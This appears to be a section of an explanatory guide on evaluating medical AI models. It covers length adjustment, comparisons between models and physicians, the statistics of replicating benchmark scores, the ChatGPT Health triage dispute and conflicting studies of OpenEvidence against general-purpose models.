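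The sample that physicians grade needs to include answers from every model. Suppose an LLM judge gives model A 64% and model B 61%, while physicians grading the same answers give A 60% and B 61%. The judge might agree with the physicians on most criteria, but A would lead only because the judge scored it higher than the physicians did.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers tend to score higher, partly because they have room to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts the score:

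adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports that an answer of 3,000 characters loses 2.9 percentage points and one of 1,000 characters gains the same amount.

In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the adjustment widened the gap between the medical model KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol from about 12 points to 16. KMed-31B averaged about 4,400 characters per answer and had an adjusted score of 43.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 3,100 characters and had an adjusted score of 59.1.

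It is less clear that judges reward length for its own sake. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question. But a model whose answers ran to about 520 characters scored no better on average than one whose answers ran to about 230. The judges seemed to reward answers for the criteria they met, regardless of length. These answers were very short, so the result may not hold for a reply of 4,000 characters.

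If that is right, the length adjustment mainly reflects how much one values a busy reader's time. Developers can also raise their scores by shortening answers. MDIA's developers cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which would add 4.7 points even if the answers met the same criteria. That is a real improvement if the cuts removed only padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports scores with and without its own length adjustment, so readers can decide for themselves.

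### Comparing models with physicians

Whether a model "outperforms doctors" depends on which doctors took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of people tested, their qualifications and recruitment, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test. A medical comparison should also state whether the physicians answered questions in their own specialty.

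The physicians' time limit and access to references should match the claim the comparison is meant to support. Five minutes without references might represent a busy clinic, while unlimited time and web access better show the best a physician can do. If the model can search the web, the physicians should be able to as well.

Physicians who helped write the key should not also provide the human score. Suppose three physicians answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, and the majority answer becomes the key. Each will match the key 84% of the time, because their own vote helped set it. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match it only 74% of the time. Recruiting separate physicians for the comparison removes this ten-point advantage.

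HealthBench Professional has one of the stronger human comparisons. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, the physicians worked on tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. They still scored lower than GPT-5.4, at 43.7 versus 48.1.

The benchmark over-samples tasks that were difficult for OpenAI's models, which probably helped the physicians, but other features probably worked against them. Physicians do not normally write chat-style replies, as The Decoder noted about the original HealthBench. Each task also has only about two criteria, so a physician who gives sound advice but omits one listed point can lose half the marks. The length adjustment may offset some of this, since a 500-character reply would gain 4.4 points.

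The physicians' lower score therefore means that they included fewer of the points other physicians had listed. Those omissions could matter a lot or very little to a patient.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported a comparison graded by physicians rather than an LLM. One group of physicians, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians rated these alongside models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it assessed, including accuracy. This is better evidence that the models' lead does not come from biased automated grading. But human raters can also be swayed by a fluent, well-organised reply, and the physicians who wrote replies were still working in an unfamiliar format.

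Hospitals usually want to know whether physicians do better with the model than without it, and comparing physicians' scores with the model's cannot show that. OpenAI's first HealthBench study came closer to testing this by asking physicians to edit models' answers. The physicians improved the answers of models available in September 2024, but by April 2025 newer models' unedited answers were outscoring physicians.

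## Running the replication and reading a changed score

Once the questions, answer key and graders are ready, the tester can run the models. A new set of questions will almost always give a different score, so the tester has to decide before the run which differences would matter, and afterwards work out what caused any that appear.

### Deciding what would count as a replication

Suppose a company reports that model A correctly answered 92% of the 500 questions in the company's private bank and model B correctly answered 87%. An independent team then runs both models on 400 questions from another source. Whether the result replicates depends on which claim is being tested.

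| Claim | Private bank | Independent set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A scores about 92% | 92% | 86% | Down 6 points |
| Model A leads model B by about 5 points | 5 points | 3.5 points | Down 1.5 points, which could easily be chance |
| Model A ranks above model B | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

A team that picked its claim after seeing these results could report success or failure as it preferred. To prevent this, it should publish the claim and the planned analysis before running anything.

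The plan also needs a margin for how much a score can change and still count as "the same level". For example, the team might decide that model A's score replicates if the whole 95% interval for the change lies within 3 points of zero. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a real one. For the same reason, a lead that is significant on one set but not on another has not necessarily shrunk.

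### Fixing the set-up

The team should record the exact version of each model, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the code that reads the answers, any tools such as web search, and the number of runs per question. Llama 4 Maverick's two MedQA scores are 47 points apart, which suggests that these details can affect a score more than the questions do. If the team plans to average three runs, it should report the average even when one run scores higher.

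Models and software also change over time, which testers call drift. The best way to detect it is to rerun the original questions alongside the new ones. If model A now scores 89% on the private bank, half of its six-point fall is unrelated to the new questions. The bank's owner must cooperate for this check to be possible.

Drift is hardest to control in consumer products, which a company can update without changing the name. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and warns that the results apply to a single point in time. Testers can at least record the test dates and save every answer.

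### How many questions it takes

The number of questions depends mainly on the smallest change that the team wants to detect. For one model on two different sets of equal size, the usual formula is

n per set = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

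| True fall in accuracy | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,840 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,750 |

Showing that a score has not changed is at least as hard as detecting a change. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on both sets, the team needs about 2,100 questions in each for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference in scores will lie within 3 points of zero.

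The size of the original set is usually fixed, and it limits a replication's chance of detecting a changed score. If the original score came from 500 questions, even an unlimited number of new questions would give only a 61% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. With MedQA's 1,273 test questions as the original set, the team would need about 2,570 new questions for an 80% chance of detecting the same fall.

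### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models takes fewer questions because both answer the same ones. In the invented example, the two models' results on the 400 independent questions might look like this:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 316 | 28 |
| Model A wrong | 14 | 42 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Of these 42 questions, model A answered 28 correctly and model B answered 14. The standard error of that 14-question gap is √42, or about 6.5 questions, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and the 95% interval for model A's lead runs from 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

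If the team compared 86% with 82.5% as though the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the lead would be 10.3 questions, and the lead would look like chance. That calculation allows for the chance that one model drew an easier set, but here both models answered the same set.

If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a true gap of 3 points takes about 870 questions to detect with 80% power.

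### When several questions share a case

All these calculations treat each question as independent evidence. Suppose instead that the 400 questions included two about each patient, and that whenever the models differed, the same model won both questions about that patient. Model A's 28 wins to 14 would then represent 14 patients to 7, and the p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.19.

Allowing for this in advance means multiplying the required number of questions by

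1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per case and ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same case. With four questions per case and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. The 1,770 questions in each set become about 3,360, or 840 cases.

After the test, a program can calculate the interval by resampling. It draws whole cases at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the lead. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated leads form the interval. Drawing individual questions instead of whole cases would make the interval too narrow.

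### A six-point fall on two scales

McNemar's test cannot assess model A's own fall from 92% to 86%, because the two sets contain different questions. The standard error of the fall comes from adding the two sets' variances:

SE = √(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.86 × 0.14/400) = 0.021

The 95% interval is therefore about 2 to 10 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The new questions may be harder. Suppose human test-takers averaged 74% on the private bank and 70% on the independent set. How their drop compares with the model's depends on whether both are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, ln(p/(1 − p)).

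| | Private bank | Independent set | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 86% | 6 | 0.63 |
| People | 74% | 70% | 4 | 0.20 |

People's scores fell by four points and the model's by six, so harder questions seem to explain most of the model's drop when it is measured in raw points. In log-odds, however, the model's drop was three times as large as people's.

The scales give different results because model A started much closer to 100%. Its share of wrong answers rose from 8% to 14%, an increase of three quarters, while people's rose from 26% to 30%, an increase of about 15%. Questions that lower people's score by four points would normally lower the score of a test-taker at 92% by less, because most of them are still easy for that test-taker. If model A had fallen by the same 0.20 in log-odds as people, it would have scored 90.4%. That leaves 4.4 points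 to explain instead of 2.

The example is too small to establish that the model's extra fall needs explaining. Even if the human averages were exact, the 95% interval for that fall of 0.43 in log-odds would run from 0.00 to 0.86. Using the log-odds scale also assumes that a harder set lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Checking this requires giving two versions of the same test to many test-takers of different ability.

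### The ImageNet remake

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran that experiment with image-recognition models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilding the test sets of the ImageNet benchmark and the smaller CIFAR-10. Developers had been competing on the same test images for almost ten years, and many people suspected that they had fitted their models to those images. The team collected new images from the original sources, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and followed the original selection process as closely as it could.

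Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The original ImageNet leader dropped to third place, though it and the new leader both scored 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divide a drop in accuracy on a new test set into three parts. Sampling error comes from chance in which images are selected, and it accounts for at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images. The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models on the old test images. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images.

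Comparing many models can separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which one model's results cannot do. Newer models had probably gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on new images. Instead, their advantage grew, with each extra point on the original test set corresponding to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is good evidence that the field's progress was real, although the comparison would not detect tuning that had inflated every model's score by the same amount, as the researchers acknowledge.

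"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" favors image selection as the explanation for the lower scores on new test images. The researchers paid workers to pick out images that showed a given object, then built three test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set whose images workers had chosen about as often as the originals, and rose by 2.1 points on the set of images they chose most often. The labels were correct in both sets, so the selection rule alone moved scores by about 14 points. A team that writes new licensing questions makes a similar choice when its reviewers discard questions they find confusing.

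The CIFAR-10 results also show that the choice of scale can change how models' drops compare. The best model fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the weakest fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. Recht and colleagues recommend the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but converts percentages using the bell curve. On that scale both models fell by 0.45, and the other five CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary fell by 0.42 to 0.47.

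A simple model in the paper explains how this could happen. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises, and every classifier falls by the same amount on the probit scale. In percentage points, the strongest ones fall least. On this scale, the invented model A fell 0.32 and people fell 0.12, so the verdict is much the same as in log-odds.

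However, people's scores may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models. A tester who relied on people's scores to measure difficulty would have concluded that the two sets were equally hard, and might have blamed overfitting for the drop in the models' scores.

### GSM1k

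A later remake tested language models and found a different pattern. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without using language models. They called this set GSM1k and initially kept it private.

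Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while others lost nothing. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Uneven drops like these can change a ranking, because a model that loses 8 points may fall behind one that scored slightly lower on GSM8k.

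The researchers checked the difficulty of the new problems in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 of the new ones.
- Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which Zhang and colleagues consider free of GSM8k contamination, did about equally well on both sets.

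None of these checks is very sensitive. The timed test had so few people that it could have missed a difference of 10% in either direction, and the two older models are too weak at arithmetic for their scores to show a small change in difficulty. The strongest evidence that the new problems are not much harder is that some models' scores did not fall at all. Much harder problems should have lowered the leading models' scores too, unless those models were so strong that the extra difficulty hardly affected them.

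Memorisation explains only part of the fall in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger falls, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the highest and lowest probabilities of all the models, yet their scores fell by similar amounts. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Developers can also inflate a score without leaking any questions, by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

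A stable score does not prove that the questions were absent from the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed GSM8k from only that model's training data. They suspect the model was good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not it had trained on the old ones.

GSM1k is a closer parallel for medical questions than the ImageNet remake, because a language model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers. The concern in the ImageNet remake was mainly repeated tuning.

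### Finding the cause of the fall

The two remakes suggest how a tester could investigate the invented model A's six-point fall.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rerun the private bank with the current model and set-up | Model A no longer scores 92% |
| Harder questions | Run several models that cannot have seen either set | They fall about as far as model A in log-odds |
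| Contamination | Compare bank questions written before and after model A's knowledge cutoff | Model A does better on the older ones, but the other models do not |
| A different format or a faulty key | Put both sets in the same format and recheck both keys | The fall shrinks |

Running other models is probably the most useful check. If five models that had never seen the bank also fell by about 0.6 in log-odds, harder questions would be enough to explain model A's result. If they fell by only 0.2, as the people did, model A's larger drop would need another explanation. The other models should have starting scores close to 92%, so the choice of scale matters less.

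With results for each question, the tester could also match questions from the two sets by item facility and topic, then compare model A's accuracy on the matched groups. Matching cannot fully correct for differences in difficulty, because people and models often struggle with different questions, as the Spanish exams showed.

Even if only model A's score falls, memorisation may not be the cause. The company may have tuned the model to the bank's style or picked the version that scored highest on the bank. The cause may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to trust the 92%, because either way the score overstates how well the model does on questions from elsewhere. It matters more to the company, which would need to know whether to remove questions from the training data or stop choosing models by their score on the bank.

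### How the answer format changed a result

A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health shows how much a result can depend on the way a model has to answer. Mount Sinai researchers tested the chatbot on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each. The researchers ran every scenario under 16 conditions, such as having someone play down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. In February they reported that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

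The prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately, and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that ChatGPT conversations do not usually go this way and that the study was misleading about real-world performance. The study argues that a chatbot that fails with clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information patients provide.

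Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a post by a member of OpenAI's health team, who said that the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. When OpenAI reran the released cases and let the model answer naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had looked worrying.

That is reasonable for a chatbot to do, but it is not a triage result. A model that asked a sensible question and then told the patient to stay at home would still count towards the 80%. The quoted post gives no new under-triage rate to compare with 51.6%. A longer conversation doesn't always help, either. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, live conversations with real people lowered chatbots' performance to 34% correct diagnoses and 44% correct management decisions.

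OpenAI was right that the 51.6% figure came from a narrow set of cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to 33 of 64 responses. Only four of the 60 scenarios had D as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses. Treating the 64 responses as independent gives a margin of error of about 12 points, but they cover only two diagnoses, and a different pair of emergencies could have produced a very different figure.

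The Macquarie University team released the first version of this study in March 2026, and its results seemed to support OpenAI's argument about format. The team tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the messages were written like a patient's and the models answered in free text. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

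The benefit of free text disappeared when the team repeated the test on Mount Sinai's original 60 scenarios. The team ran six models in four formats, changing the wording and the form of the answer separately. Physicians had given some scenarios two acceptable levels of urgency, and either counted as correct.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 scenarios | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
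|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The two versions of the study differed in more than the answer format. The earlier version used the team's own scenarios, and its ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than Mount Sinai's. It also changed the wording, the answer format and the background instructions to the model all at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their first claim, that natural interaction rescues triage, does not hold in general.

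Much of the under-triage in free text depends on how the graders converted advice into a letter. Two language models graded the answers, and every emergency response they marked too low got a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the tested models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they often gave this advice a C. When the tested models had to give a letter for the same message, they chose D every time.

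This does not prove that the models gave the same advice in both formats. They produced a new answer each time, so having to choose a letter may have changed the recommendation itself.

The larger format effect is also better supported than the smaller one. With patient-style messages, models answered correctly only in the letter format in 68 pairs of responses and only in free text in 22. When patient-style messages with letters were compared with the original prompt, the split was 32 to 13 in favor of the patient-style messages. Both results have low p-values under McNemar's test, but the test treats 720 responses as independent when they came from 60 scenarios, with two runs per model. If the two runs always matched, the smaller gap of 19 would be twice its corrected standard error, which is borderline, and the larger gap of 46 would be 3.4 times its corrected standard error. The shared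 scenarios could widen both confidence intervals further, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues have not yet corrected for this.

The 16.7% also does not directly refute Mount Sinai's 51.6%. The Macquarie team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in its region, and used only one of the 16 versions of each scenario. On the same versions, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four, so the closest comparison is 16.7% against 25%.

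One of Mount Sinai's findings held up. ChatGPT Health answered C in 15 of 16 responses to the asthma case that described only symptoms. The six models in the Macquarie test also gave an answer below D in 8 of 12 responses to that case with the original prompt, and they did no better in the other formats. But it is unclear whether C is a mistake. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who reviewed the Macquarie results did not accept that D was the only defensible answer.

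*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, notes that a single-message test cannot show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions and every model gets the same information. Testing ChatGPT Health itself this way on emergencies from many diagnoses would give a much better estimate of how often it fails to send people to hospital.

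## Two sets of physicians' questions with opposite results

In June 2026, two research teams compared OpenEvidence, a medical search engine, with general-purpose models on questions that clinicians had asked in their daily work. The general-purpose models did better on questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital system's own GPT service, while OpenEvidence did better on questions from its own users.

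The opposite results may be partly because each kind of tool does best on the questions people choose to send it. But the teams also used different tool versions, graders and grading methods. Results on a benchmark that appears in both studies suggest that the source of the questions can't explain everything.

### The NYU study

In a *Nature Medicine* paper published on 12 June, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The general models did better on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and the Real Clinical Queries (RCQ), a set of 100 queries from NYU's GPT service.

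Twelve US physicians graded the RCQ answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve, chosen at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included the AI summaries from Google Search as a free alternative that any clinician could use. These are the results in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the team's replies:

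| System | Mean score | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

UpToDate's position may depend on how refusals were scored. If the graders gave every refusal a 1 on all four criteria, and the mean includes those scores, UpToDate averaged 3.68 on the queries it answered, about the same as Gemini. OpenEvidence refused too few queries for this to explain its lower score.

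The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, partly because most scores were high. But all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times if each physician were equally likely to rank either group higher. Each system's mean comes from 300 gradings, so random disagreement mostly cancels out, but any preference shared by all the graders would remain. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher quoted in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), thinks this kind of grading favours general models because they are more fluent.

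OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The graders' notes on low-scoring answers only partly support this. The team sorted the notes by type of problem and counted 52 problems for OpenEvidence and between 8 and 21 for each general model. Of the 52, 13 were disorganised answers and four were factual errors, but 15 were omissions of clinical content and 12 were omissions of safety information. These counts are rough, because notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards.

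Clarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap either. If the overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three. Raising its clarity score to 3.37 would close only a third to a half of its gap with the general models.

### How RCQ came to be added

The version of the paper that the team submitted in December 2025 had no RCQ. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench. The only HealthBench grader was GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, which had also created the benchmark and one of the tested models. One referee objected that both benchmarks were public and that the team had neither checked for contamination nor used any held-out questions. The editor asked the team to resolve the contamination problem and add blinded grading by clinicians.

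The team responded by building RCQ, testing newer general models and replacing GPT-4.1 with a panel of three judges. But the judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were the same three general models being tested. The referee then argued that the physicians' grading should be the main evidence, and the team agreed to describe HealthBench as supplementary.

Another weakness of the public benchmarks was that the clinical tools answered the questions between September and November 2025, while the general models answered them in February 2026. Only RCQ compared all the systems at about the same time.

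The referee also suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The team refused because length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from a product. This is reasonable for comparing products, but it makes it harder to tell whether the general models gave better medical advice or just presented it better.

### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence called for a retraction, complaining mainly of contamination. That is a fair criticism of the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it explains the RCQ results poorly because the team had never published those queries. The queries had passed through a GPT service, so GPT-5.2 is the model most likely to have been exposed to them, yet Gemini scored higher.

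OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards style. In a post quoted by Kucharski, it gave the example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. The company also complained that the team had added RCQ late and had not explained how it selected the queries (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

Adding new data at a referee's request is normal in peer review. How the team selected the queries is a more serious concern, because it chose them knowing which result it had already reported. The supplementary material includes the grading rubric and sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the 100 are typical. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, also criticised the sample as too small and impossible to reproduce.

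OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the researchers had asked for access to its API, which lets programs send it questions, to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stands by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required. The team was already querying OpenEvidence in September 2025, so a later API request could not have prompted the study. Even if the allegation is true, blinding would have made it hard for a conflict to influence the grading, but a conflict could still have influenced the choice of queries.

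### The study on OpenEvidence's queries

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The results appeared less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on Real-POCQi, a set of 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June.

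Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each query slightly to protect privacy. A physician in the relevant specialty then compared two unnamed systems' answers side by side on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. The other 40% were ties.

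OpenEvidence's win difference against all three general models was 24.7 points for accuracy and between 26 and 39 points for the other criteria. Claude's and Gemini's win differences for accuracy were close to zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1 points.

The 39 points are for quality of sources and warrant some caution. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned. Accuracy and completeness are better criteria for comparing the two studies because both teams measured them.

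OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the queries, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of those emailed completed the survey, and they may differ from other physicians. They may also have guessed that OpenEvidence's product was in the test because the invitation came from OpenEvidence.

The researchers guarded against some of these problems. They have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and they fixed the statistical plan in advance. The statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also released all the questions, answers and ratings. These steps protect the analysis, but they don't show whether the results would be the same with queries from another source or physicians recruited by another organisation.

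### Doximity's own comparison

A third company, Doximity, also came first in its own comparison. Doximity is a professional network for clinicians and makes a tool called DoxGPT. In its *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians preferred DoxGPT's answer in 61% of 1,315 comparisons, OpenEvidence's in 26% and ChatGPT's in 10%.

Doximity recruited physicians who had never used DoxGPT and paid them to put a question of their own to DoxGPT and one other tool of their choice, then pick the better answer. They knew which tool had given each answer. Some of their reasons for choosing an answer were unrelated to its medical content, such as faster responses and the absence of full-screen adverts.

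The figures of 61% and 26% also exaggerate DoxGPT's lead over OpenEvidence, because OpenEvidence could win only when a physician had chosen it as the other tool. If physicians chose it in 65% of comparisons, OpenEvidence would have won 40% of those (26/65), and DoxGPT would have won the other 60%.

In two thirds of all comparisons, physicians described the better answer as "nearly the same" or only a "bit better". Most of OpenEvidence's wins in Feng and colleagues' study were also narrow. When only "much better" counted as a win, its win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6.

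### What the data can rule out

The NYU study and Feng and colleagues' study differ in at least seven ways:

| | NYU study (RCQ) | Feng and colleagues (Real-POCQi) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 queries to NYU's GPT service | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence | February 2026, through the website | June 2026, through the API |
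| Grading | Each answer scored alone | Two answers compared |
| Graders | 12 physicians, assigned at random | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Who ran the grading | The NYU team | OpenEvidence, which paid the graders |
| Data released | Rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |

Newer general models can't explain the reversal, since they should have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and lost to it in the June study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but the company gave its product no version number, so it is hard to say what changed.

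Feng and colleagues repeated their analysis on different parts of the data, which helps to test several other explanations.

| OpenEvidence's win difference (points) | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, citations hidden | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| Citations shown | 35.7 | 51.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 44.3 |
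| Graders without an account | 22.6 | 30.6 |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 18.8 |

Showing the citations increased OpenEvidence's lead, but it was ahead without them. Longer answers also did better, yet OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter. Length matters more for GPT-5.5, whose answers were shorter than the other system's in 83% of comparisons. When GPT-5.5 gave the longer answer, its win difference for accuracy was 2.1 points, compared with −21.1 across all its comparisons, so asking it for fuller answers might have changed its ranking.

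Loyalty to OpenEvidence does not fully explain the result either, because physicians without an account also preferred its answers. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, even though GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers. Accounts with OpenEvidence or payments from it can't explain the models' judgments, though the models may favor the same style of answer as the physicians.

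The HealthBench results are the most useful for separating the explanations because both teams used questions from this benchmark, which came from neither OpenEvidence's users nor NYU's clinicians. OpenEvidence still lost at NYU and won in Feng and colleagues' study, so the source of the questions cannot be the only reason that the results differ. The teams used different samples of HealthBench, but the grading or the version of OpenEvidence is a more likely explanation. NYU had language models grade answers from 2025 against a rubric, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers from June 2026.

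The source of the questions may still matter somewhat. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 10.6 points smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' queries, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 23 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Another reason to expect the source of the questions to matter is that clinicians choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up facts such as drug doses, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many clinicians do the same, the queries in each tool's records will favour that tool.

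The queries may also differ in length. Palmer reports that NYU's were short and OpenEvidence's far longer. But Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 queries, all with 30 words or fewer. One is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". Length therefore seems unlikely to explain the opposite results unless the NYU queries were only a few words long.

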